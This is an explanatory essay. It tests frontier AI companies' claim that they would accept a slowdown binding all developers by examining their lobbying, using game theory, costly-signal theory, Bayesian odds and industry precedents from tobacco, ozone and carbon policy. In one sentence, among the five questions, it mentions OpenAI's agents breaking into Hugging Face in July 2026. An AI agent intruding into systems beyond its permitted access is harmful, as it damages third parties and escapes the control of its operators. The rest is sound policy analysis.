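# AI companies' lobbying as a test of the claim that they would slow down if everyone had to

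## The claim that AI companies would slow down if all were bound

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models, including Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm; and Meta, which owns Facebook. Lawmakers call such companies frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold of computing power, cost or revenue. Senior people at some of these companies say openly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Oreskovic reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026).

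Several AI companies explain why they don't pause development with what can be called the coordination defense. They say that a company need not pause alone, because only restraint that binds all developers would reduce the risk, and that they would accept such restraint. The argument against pausing alone explains what they are doing now, but their willingness to accept shared restraint is a promise about circumstances that have never existed. Nobody can check that promise directly, but a company that would accept a rule binding everyone ought to support such rules when legislators propose them.

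### What the companies have said

Anthropic has set out the argument most fully. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for deciding which safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise, citing a "collective action problem" in which the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, Anthropic wrote, that "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set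 the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding list of measures for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It said it would most like third parties to have authority over all relevant frontier developers and to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic kept the collective action passage in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July.

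The size of this change is open to dispute. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. Rivals were also only part of the reason. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and safeguards that no company could build by itself. Its example of such a safeguard was security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND describes as currently impossible and likely to need help from the national security community. This last problem would remain even if every competitor stopped.

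An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) turns the promise into conditions for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research itself. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their standard, and delay until it does. The conditions don't cover the likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" then. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself and can rewrite the policy, so even the firm conditions fall well short of a binding legal duty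 with a penalty for breach.

Demis Hassabis, the cofounder of Google DeepMind, has made the claim much more briefly. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied, and went on to describe an international research centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, for the last steps towards human-level AI. The exchange appears in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright called Hassabis's answer "actually a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other players to agree any time soon.

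OpenAI's nearest equivalent is *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki 2026), published on 8 June 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It called for an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". It gave the familiar reason that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. Anthropic had published a similar statement the week before, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted. In September, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) went further and asked for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

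OpenAI is an awkward case, though, because it has also acted alone. In August it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had halted any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pachocki's September essay contains a promise to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI is therefore not relying on the pure form of the coordination defense, but it does say that lone pauses won't be enough. That seems to be a common view by now. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

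Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has not joined them. His August 2026 essay, which Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) covered, treats control by a single entity as AI's biggest risk. The following month he complained that some labs train more advanced models and then do not release them, which he called "quite dangerous", as The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reported. His complaint is about release more than training, but it implies that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary and might do harm. Meta would therefore not contradict anything he has claimed if it opposed a rule that could slow everyone. Not everyone at Meta agrees with him. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes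 necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The collective action problem

A company can race while calling for a rule against racing without being hypocritical, as a two-company example shows. Suppose companies A and B each choose to pause or to race, and score the outcomes as below. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They stand for whatever the company cares about, which could be profit or the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

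| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets *x* |
| **A races** | A gets *x*, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

According to the coordination defense, each company prefers joint restraint (a payoff of 3) to a race (1), and a race to pausing alone (0). The implications depend on *x*, the payoff from racing while the other company pauses.

Suppose *x* is 4, because the prize for getting there first is enormous. Then A does better by racing whatever B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A voluntary agreement doesn't fix it, since each company gains by breaking the agreement, but a law can. If the law puts a 2-point penalty on racing, a company that races gets 2 against a rival that pauses and −1 against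 one that races. Pausing would get it 3 and 0, so it does better by pausing in both cases. Both companies should therefore want the law, including one that would break a voluntary agreement.

If *x* is only 2, perhaps because an uncontrolled race frightens even the winner, each company wants to pause as long as the other does. If B pauses with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should pause if *p* is above one half. Trust, or a way to verify what the other lab is doing, might then be enough to get both to pause. Anthropic's conditions about competitors with strong safety measures seem to fit this second game better than the first.

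A third kind of company has the 3 and the 1 swapped, because it expects to win the race and so prefers racing to joint restraint. Without a rule, it races as the other two kinds do, so what a company trains doesn't show which kind it is. It also loses nothing by giving the same speech about coordination.

Critics can also dispute the value of 0 assigned to pausing alone. A lone pause might do some good by taking one competitor out of the race or by alarming governments into acting. If pausing alone is better than racing, the first half of the coordination defense fails, and the company should pause whatever the others do. Lobbying records can't settle whether pausing alone is better, but they can help test the second half of the defense, the claim that the company would accept restraint if it applied to everyone.

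### Whom the rule would have to bind

The companies do not all mean the same thing by "everyone" in these statements, and the claim comes in three versions.

In the leading-companies version of the claim, "all" means only the handful of US labs at the frontier. Altman seemed to have this version in mind when he told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI could pace its development, perhaps together with several other labs, though some labs might not agree. Ghaffary and Metz reported his remarks in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, citing people who did not want to be named.

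The US-market version of the claim requires that every developer selling in the United States be bound, wherever it is headquartered. An ordinary national law could bind all of them, and a state law could bind many of them.

The worldwide version of the claim requires every developer to be bound, including those in China. Hassabis holds something close to it. He said at Davos that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", then softened this to agreement on "some kind of minimum standards". The international organisation that Altman and Pachocki want also fits this version. Anthropic's position is harder to classify. It writes of "all relevant frontier AI developers", and the trigger in its appendix refers to all competitors with highly capable models. The criterion is capability, with no mention of geography, so a Chinese lab would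 count once its models were close enough in capability.

What consistency requires of a company depends on which version of the claim it holds. A company that sincerely holds the worldwide version can oppose a California bill without contradiction, because the bill would leave foreign rivals free, but it should then be pushing hard for international agreements. A company that holds the leading-companies version can't use foreign rivals as a reason to oppose the bill. A warning sign is a company that cites its American rivals when explaining why it can't pause, but cites China when a bill would bind those same rivals.

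### How a rule becomes law in the United States

Most of the concrete proposals so far have come from US states. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". Readers outside the US may find it odd that California or New York can regulate a global industry, so the next few paragraphs explain how this works.

A member of the state legislature introduces a bill. Committees hold hearings, amend it, and often kill it without a vote of the full chamber. Every state but Nebraska has two chambers, and both must pass the same text. The bill then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. A vetoed bill dies unless the legislature overrides the veto, which in California and New York takes two thirds of each chamber. Overrides are rare, so the governor's decision is usually final. New York governors also use the threat of a veto to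 bargain, and sign a bill once legislators agree to pass changes to it afterwards. A company can therefore try to stop or weaken a bill in committee, at the floor votes and in the governor's office.

A state can regulate companies that do business with its residents, even if they are based elsewhere. California is in an unusually strong position because it is a huge market and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based there. A California law can come fairly close to binding every developer that sells in the US, but it can't bind a lab abroad that has no dealings with the state.

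Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or courts can infer preemption where a company could not obey both laws or where the state law would obstruct Congress's aims. A federal law can set a floor, which allows stricter state laws, or a ceiling, which displaces them. A bill must pass both chambers of Congress, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a determined minority. The president can veto a bill but generally cannot cancel a state law by executive order without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

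### Why look at lobbying

The most direct test of the coordination defense would be a real offer of joint restraint that every rival was ready to sign, but there has been no such offer. In a September 2026 interview, Altman was asked why he didn't get in a room with the heads of the rival labs and make a plan, and he answered "I think that will happen". On the day the interview appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for coordination across the US industry and between countries. But as Oreskovic pointed out, it was unclear whether such a pact would mean a full stop or a slowdown, or who would monitor the parties. The pact might also be illegal, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support".

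A statute avoids most of these problems. It binds rivals whether or not they trust each other, and companies that obey it are not colluding. Legislators have already proposed such bills, and frontier developers had to decide whether to support them, oppose them, ask for amendments or stay silent. Those choices carried real stakes, unlike an answer on a stage in Davos, and some are recorded in signed letters and spending disclosures.

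Anthropic has more or less conceded that its lobbying is relevant. Under version 3.1 of its policy, it must report what it did "to encourage appropriate regulatory action" if it decides that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers create anyway. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

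## What the claim predicts about lobbying

The coordination defense is a claim about what a company wants. Getting from there to a prediction about what its lobbyists will do takes an argument with three premises:

1. The company wants restraint on AI development, as long as the restraint binds every developer that matters.
2. A binding rule on all those developers would supply that condition.
3. A company that wants an outcome, and can help to bring it about, will support it.
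4. So the company will support such rules when legislators propose them.

If a company opposes such a rule, at least one premise must be false for that company. If the false premise is 2 or 3, the company may still have been sincere. Critics tend to assume that premise 1 is false and conclude that the company never meant what it said.

### Where the argument can fail

Premise 1, the claim under test, is vague because "restraint" could mean slower training, a block on releasing dangerous models, or only more testing before release. In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) says its current policy framework "focuses on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous AI systems". It adds that policymakers "may also need to target the pace of AI development directly". So Anthropic can back a rule that blocks releases while undecided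 about one that slows training, even though the coordination defense is mainly about pausing development.

Saying that a company wants something is also a simplification. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a technical employee at OpenAI, as writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". That is good evidence of what Gao wants, but OpenAI's executives decide what its lobbyists ask for.

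Premise 2 fails if the rule doesn't cover the rivals the company is worried about. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual reason for not pausing in September 2026: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as Axios quoted him. Anthropic included a similar worry in a policy goal it set in February 2026, now archived in its *Previous goals* (2026), which was to develop proposals that manage AI risk globally without "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies". A US law that slowed American labs but not Chinese ones might well fail that standard, so Anthropic could oppose it and stay consistent.

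This exception could make the test useless, because no American law binds everyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI companies tie their pleas for regulatory relief directly to geopolitical rivalry. A company can cite China whether or not it is being honest. But if a company fears six rivals, a law that binds five of them still removes much of the pressure to race, unless the sixth is setting the pace. A company that rejects the law because of the sixth should be able to name that rival and explain why it matters so much.

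Premise 2 can also fail when a rule applies to every rival but doesn't require any of them to slow down, such as a law that makes all developers publish their safety plans. Such a law doesn't meet the condition in the coordination defense. A company may have good reasons to support it, but that support doesn't show that the company would accept a slowdown.

### Accepting a rule and campaigning for one

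The weakest premise is probably the third, because a company could be willing to accept a rule that bound everyone without being willing to spend money and political favour to get one. Many people, for example, would accept a higher tax to pay for a new bridge but will never write to a legislator about it.

Lobbying for a shared rule is itself a collective action problem. The rule benefits every company that wants it, including those that did nothing to get it passed, so each would rather let a rival pay for the campaign and make enemies. This is a better excuse for not lobbying in an industry of thousands of firms than in one with a handful of frontier developers, where each company's support is noticeable and signing a letter takes little effort.

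Some of the companies have promised only to accept a general slowdown, which does not commit them to lobbying for one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, "we are committed to doing as well or better". He took the competitors' behaviour as given and promised to match it. Hassabis's answer at Davos has a similar limit, because if every other big company were already willing to pause, there would be little need to advocate for a pause.

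Kaplan's remark appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz holds the companies to a higher standard, arguing that they can't treat the lack of political will as beyond their influence. If a company changes its plans because nobody else wants some measure, he says, it needs to have been calling for that measure and explaining why. He hasn't seen Anthropic's leaders do this over the years.

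Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, replied in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the situation might be different if there were strong political will to slow AI down as much as safety required, but there isn't, and "overreaching" can do damage. This is a serious point, since a company that loses credibility by making a hopeless demand may have less influence when it supports a modest bill that could pass. It is also a very convenient point for a company that would rather not slow down. One reader, I.M.J. McInnis, answered that political will is "not a totally exogenous oh-well thing", and that frontier developers have a responsibility to build it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

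The general dispute doesn't need to be settled for Anthropic, because the company has promised to campaign and so can no longer argue that it only promised to go along with what others decided. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls its industry-wide recommendations the "north star" for the company's public policy work and says the company will strive to advance them through "policy advocacy", among other means. In June 2026 Amodei announced two proposals, one for a law on testing frontier models and the other on workers who lose their jobs to AI, and said that Anthropic meant to put substantial money behind them.

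A fair version of the prediction is weaker than the numbered argument's conclusion. A company that says it would accept restraint should at least not work to defeat a rule that meets its own conditions. If it has also promised to push for such rules, it should support them publicly and put some effort into getting them passed. Opposing such a rule counts against any company that said it would accept restraint, while staying silent counts mainly against one that also promised to push for it.

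### Three kinds of company

Three hypotheses cover most of what a company might be doing when it gives the coordination defense:

- The *sincere* company accepts rules that slow it down, provided they bind its rivals as well.
- The *rule-shaping* company wants only rules that it can meet without slowing down.
- The *evading* company uses the coordination defense to put rules off.

In the payoff table for two competing companies, the sincere company prefers joint restraint to a race. The rule-shaping and evading companies prefer the race, at least when they actually face the choice. None of the three is necessarily lying. Executives at a rule-shaping company may honestly believe that testing and disclosure are enough, and those at an evading company may have convinced themselves, each time a law is proposed, that it should come a little later. The hypotheses describe how a company responds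 to rules, and that response can change with the company's leadership or its position in the race.

A company trying to avoid regulation can say that Congress should act instead of the states, or that only a treaty will work, without opposing regulation outright. Honest companies say these things too, so it is more useful to look at what a company does when the forum it prefers isn't available. Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 even though it said that frontier safety is best addressed at the federal level. A company trying to avoid regulation would more likely have called for federal action without endorsing the state bill.

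The hypotheses make different predictions for different kinds of rule. A *transparency law* requires disclosure and incident reports but doesn't let anyone stop a model. A *restraining rule* can delay or stop a model's training or release. A *bare moratorium* bans state AI laws without replacing them with a federal rule.

| Proposal | Sincere company | Rule-shaping company | Evading company |
|---|---|---|---|
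| Transparency law | Supports it | Supports it if it already does most of what the law requires | Often supports it, because refusing would look bad |
| Restraining rule that could pass | Supports it, or asks for changes that keep the power to stop a model | Opposes it, or asks for changes that remove that power | Opposes it, or says that someone else should act first |
| Restraining rule that can't pass | Supports it | May support it | May support it |
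| Bare moratorium | Usually opposes it | Depends on what the state laws demand | Supports it |

These predictions are tendencies, and strategic motives can produce exceptions to any of them. The sincere and rule-shaping companies would lobby the same way on a transparency law, and their lobbying would differ clearly only on a restraining rule that has a chance of passing.

### Five questions to ask about a proposal

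How much can be learned from a company's position on a bill depends on the bill. Five questions help to judge how well a proposal tests the claim.

1. **Is it binding?** There has to be a legal duty with a penalty for breach. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune reported that the labs wanted "neutral, government-backed guidance", but a company can want guidance without wanting a penalty for ignoring it. The penalty must also be large enough to matter. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where racing against a rival that pauses pays 4, a penalty of half a point would still leave each company better off racing (3.5 against 3, or 0.5 against 0). Only a penalty above 1 point changes the choice.

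2. **Does it reach the rivals the company cites?** The standard here comes from the company's own earlier statements about which rivals keep it from pausing. "All" need not mean every start-up. Anthropic itself wants regulators to spare smaller developers from unnecessary burdens, and asks countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

3. **Can it delay or stop a model?** If it can't, support for it doesn't tell us whether the company would accept delay. It matters whether the rule covers training or only release, since a company barred from releasing a model might still use it internally to build the next one. It also matters who decides that a model is too dangerous. GovAI notes that under Anthropic's older policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A law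 that left this judgment to the developers would have the same weakness, and a rule-shaping company could support it comfortably.

4. **Could it pass?** The relevant chance is the one that informed people would have given when the company took its position, since hindsight makes every failed bill look doomed. Bessent's remark suggests poor odds for any federal rule that slows AI as long as this administration holds the veto. The economic stakes push the same way: Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. A restraining bill in a state legislature may have better odds.

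5. **Did the company's position cost it anything?** Support is costly if it exposes the company to a real loss of money, time, political favour or freedom to act. A transparency law costs little to a company that already publishes what the law requires.

The question about cost draws on the theory of *costly signals*, which scholars of international relations developed to explain how a state can show that it means what it says. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that nobody can credibly reveal a private intention when others know that they have a reason to bluff. The usual solution is to do something that a bluffer would find too costly. For instance, a state that means to fight can mobilise its army, which a bluffing state will often be unwilling to pay for.

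CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in 2023 and distinguished four kinds of cost, which carry over to lobbying fairly well. A company *ties its hands* when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as by endorsing a named bill. It pays a *sunk cost* when it spends money it can't get back, such as on a campaign for the bill. *Installment costs* fall due later, as when a company agrees to years of outside inspection. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the company can earn them back over time, as it might if a safety team hired early to meet a future law later helped to win customers.

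Promises that tie a company's hands are the least reliable of these signals in this setting, because breaking one hurts the company only if people punish it. Money already spent lobbying on a bill is harder to take back. Anthropic drew a lot of criticism when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, but Mowshowitz expected that it could probably get away with it.

### How far one position should move the odds

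Even a good test gives only some evidence, and it helps to be explicit about how much. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, has a simple form for comparing two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second, as judged before the observation. The *posterior odds* are the same ratio after the observation. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

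Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sincere company would back a transparency law with probability 0.9, and an evading company would do so with probability 0.6, since complying would be easy and refusing would look bad. If a company backs the law, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who started at even odds (1 to 1) should now hold odds of 1.5 to 1 that the company is sincere, which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

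So the endorsement raises a neutral observer's confidence that the company would accept a slowdown from 50% to 60%, which is useful but far from conclusive. The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If an evading company would back the law with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.125 and the observer ends up at 53%.

The same endorsement may not help distinguish a sincere company from a rule-shaping one. If both would back the law with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the endorsement doesn't change the odds. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 seems close to this case, because the law requires the kind of safety framework that the company already had. The endorsement is some evidence that Anthropic isn't evading rules, but very little evidence that it would accept a rule that slowed it down.

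A restraining rule with a real chance of passing is a much better test. Suppose, again for illustration, that a sincere company would back it with probability 0.7 and a rule-shaping company with probability 0.1. Support for the rule then has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises a 50% probability that the company is sincere to about 88%. A single position on such a bill can outweigh several endorsements of transparency laws, though combining many observations has its own complications.

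### Hopeless bills and silence

Support for a rule that can't pass is nearly worthless as evidence because it costs an insincere company almost nothing. Suppose a rule would cost such a company $2 billion in delayed revenue, and endorsing it would earn the company praise worth $1 million. If the endorsement raises the rule's chance of becoming law by two percentage points, the expected cost is $40 million, so the company keeps quiet. If the rule is hopeless and the endorsement raises its chance by only one in a million, the expected cost is $2,000, so the company endorses it for the praise.

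Sincere and evading companies will then behave almost identically. If a sincere company would act this way with probability 0.9 and an evading one with probability 0.85, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and seeing the behavior raises the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to only 51%. General calls for a worldwide treaty are also weak evidence of sincerity if the company making them expects no treaty.

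Endorsing a doomed bill can still hurt a company, for example if it angers an administration that buys the company's products or regulates its exports. A bill may also be doomed partly because the company and its allies worked against it. A company shouldn't be able to help defeat a bill and then dismiss it as unrealistic, so any estimate of whether a rule could pass should set aside the company's own efforts to stop it.

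If endorsing a law counts as evidence that a company is sincere, failing to endorse it must count as evidence against. In the transparency example, a sincere company fails to back the law with probability 0.1 and an evading company with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio for a missing endorsement is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which lowers a 50% probability that the company is sincere to 20%.

A company that doesn't endorse may either stay silent or openly oppose, and opposition is usually stronger evidence against sincerity. Suppose the sincere company's 0.1 probability of not endorsing consists of 0.08 for silence and 0.02 for opposition, while the evading company's 0.4 consists of 0.2 for each. Silence then lowers the probability of sincerity from 50% to 29%, and opposition lowers it to 9%.

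How much weight to give a company's silence on a bill depends on whether a sincere company would have spoken. Silence is weak evidence if the bill died in committee within weeks, or if the company had never taken a position in that state. It is much stronger evidence if the company has lobbyists at the legislature, comments on other AI bills and has told the public that only a law can solve the problem. A company doesn't count as silent if its trade association is fighting the bill.

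Anthropic promises in its roadmap to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for policies on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. If it publishes neither, its silence will be easy to interpret, because it can't claim to have overlooked the question.

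## Other reasons a company may back or oppose a rule

Any likelihood ratio for a lobbying position depends on guesses about how often companies back rules they don't want and oppose rules they could accept. Companies in other industries have done both, and economists and political scientists have identified several reasons.

### Backing a rule without wanting restraint

A rule can raise the profits of a company that it binds. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a market in which one large firm competes with many small ones. A new rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, so they sell less, the market price rises, and the large firm earns more on everything it sells. If the large firm keeps its output the same and the rule doesn't change what buyers want, their equations imply that

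price rise = rivals' added cost per unit × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

where *r* is the number of extra units the small firms would sell if the price rose by $1, and *d* is the number of units by which total purchases would fall. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 1 million, *d* is 2 million and the rule adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit. The price then rises by $3, so the large firm gains from any version of the rule that adds less than $3 to its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

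An AI testing law would more likely work through another mechanism in their paper, in which the extra cost drives some small firms out and keeps others from entering. A company with this motive will want the law to cover small competitors and impose duties the company already meets, while a company that wants restraint will accept an exemption for developers too small to be dangerous and duties that cost it more than they cost its rivals. Anthropic's request that regulators spare smaller developers therefore counts somewhat against the explanation that it supports AI laws to burden competitors, though a law can still hurt a frontier rival that has spent less on safety.

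Companies that profit from a rule often have allies who want it for moral reasons. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named this alliance after two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they took over the Sunday trade. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, and was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might get rid of costly rules.

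Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It is crude partly because it assigns the two motives to different people. An executive at an AI company can fear a catastrophe and also own shares that a rule would make more valuable, and may not know which motive is driving their position. The way to tell the motives apart is to find a clause on which they conflict. A company that allied with safety groups for the money will try to remove a provision those groups want if it could delay the company's own next model.

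A company may also support a rule because it expects a worse one otherwise. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, distinguish what a business wants from its "induced" or "strategic" preferences, which reflect what it thinks it can get. They place policies along a line and have legislators choose between two neighbouring options. A company that wants no rule will support the weaker of two strict bills if those are the only bills available, and anyone who looks only at that choice will count it as a supporter of regulation.

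Their history of the American welfare state gives the example of workers' compensation. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers, 95% of whom favoured automatic compensation for workplace accidents. Lawsuits by injured workers were expensive and unpredictable, so employers wanted a law to replace them. None of the state laws that followed would have threatened local firms' profits, even if other states had done nothing. The employers' support was real, but it didn't show that they would have accepted a law that reduced their profits.

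Support for a law after it has passed is even harder to interpret. Many employers fought the Social Security Act of 1935 and later accepted it. Hacker and Pierson suggest that employers who shift in this way may see no prospect of repeal, may have softened the law while officials were putting it into effect, or may really have changed their minds. So the position a company took while the outcome was still open counts most.

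A company may back a mild bill only to head off a stricter one. The best evidence of this is that it loses interest once the stricter bill has failed. If it keeps campaigning for the mild bill, or asked for it before anyone threatened a stricter one, its support is more likely to be sincere.

### Tobacco, ozone and carbon

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, is the best-documented case of a company campaigning for its own regulation. In 1995 it joined other companies in suing to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and much of the food supply, from restricting cigarette sales to minors. Within a few years it was asking Congress to put tobacco under the FDA's authority. In 2004, Philip Morris and major health groups supported identical House and Senate bills to do so, a clear example of an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists (Givel 2005).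 Congress passed a version of the law in June 2009.

Lawsuits forced Philip Morris to release its internal documents. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched them and found that the company supported regulation as part of a broader effort to repair its public image, which was hurting its stock price, political influence and employee morale. The company also hoped to improve its position in court. Malone told UCSF (2005), her university, that the company's own market research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

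*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) sets out what each side got from the US tobacco law. The FDA gained authority to reduce nicotine and restrict marketing, and cigarette packs were to carry large graphic warnings. But the law prohibits the agency from banning cigarettes or cutting nicotine to zero. It exempts products already on the market in February 2007 from the approval process for new ones, and stops states from setting their own product standards. It also gives the industry three nonvoting seats on the scientific advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues are critics of the compromise, but one of their points applies even to a perfect law: regulation tends to preserve the status quo, which favored Philip Morris as the market leader. The chief executive of its parent company endorsed the bill while repeating his objections to parts that could limit what companies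 said about their products.

The company was less enthusiastic about rules it had not helped to shape. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how it fought ingredient disclosure in Massachusetts through trade associations and other businesses, which made the opposition look local and broad. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that cigarette companies sued over the graphic warnings after the 2009 law passed and were still winning delays in December 2022. The lawsuits are evidence about the industry, but not necessarily about Philip Morris.

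So a company can spend years campaigning for a binding rule without wanting to sell less of its product. The documents showed the company's motive in this case, but outsiders have no comparable archive for AI companies. They can still look at which powers a company asks legislators to remove from a bill, and at what its trade associations oppose elsewhere.

DuPont's conduct over the ozone layer is closer to what the coordination defense describes. The company was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. In the early 1980s it opposed further regulation, partly through a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. In 1986 both began to support international limits. The following year governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of CFCs. In March 1988,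 shortly after scientists reported new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs altogether, more than the treaty then required.

DuPont had commercial reasons as well. It feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave European producers free, and it was well placed to sell substitutes, which could only compete if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market. Nobody can cleanly separate these motives from concern about the ozone layer, because both were reasons to support the same rule. This may not matter much when testing a promise, since a company that said it would accept a limit binding everyone, and then accepted one, has done what it said. The same would be true of an AI company with a commercial interest in shared restraint. It would be useful to observe whether the company still supports the rule when a rival stands to gain more from it, and whether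 it goes beyond the rule when the evidence of danger gets stronger.

A company may also back a rule without meaning for it to pass, as ExxonMobil may have done with a carbon tax. The oil company had said since 2009 that it favoured one. In 2021 Keith McCoy, one of its senior lobbyists in Washington, told people he thought were recruiters that a carbon tax wasn't going to happen and that supporting one gave the company something to talk about. They worked for Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, and Channel 4 News broadcast the video of the conversation. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks and said they didn't represent the company's position.

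McCoy was only one employee. An opponent of the company recorded him secretly, and he may have been showing off to a prospective employer. ExxonMobil had also pledged $1 million in 2018 to a campaign for a carbon tax, though that is a small sum for a company of its size. But McCoy's explanation fits what an insincere company would do with a bill that had no chance of passing. A company that wanted the tax would pick a particular bill, with a rate and a start date, and send its lobbyists to win votes for it. The same test applies to an AI company that calls for a global treaty or a new federal agency.

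### Opposing a rule while wanting restraint

A company that would accept restraint can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill. The most obvious is that the bill doesn't cover its main rivals, such as foreign developers at the frontier. A company with this objection should want the bill to cover more developers. If it asks legislators to weaken the requirements instead, coverage probably wasn't its real objection.

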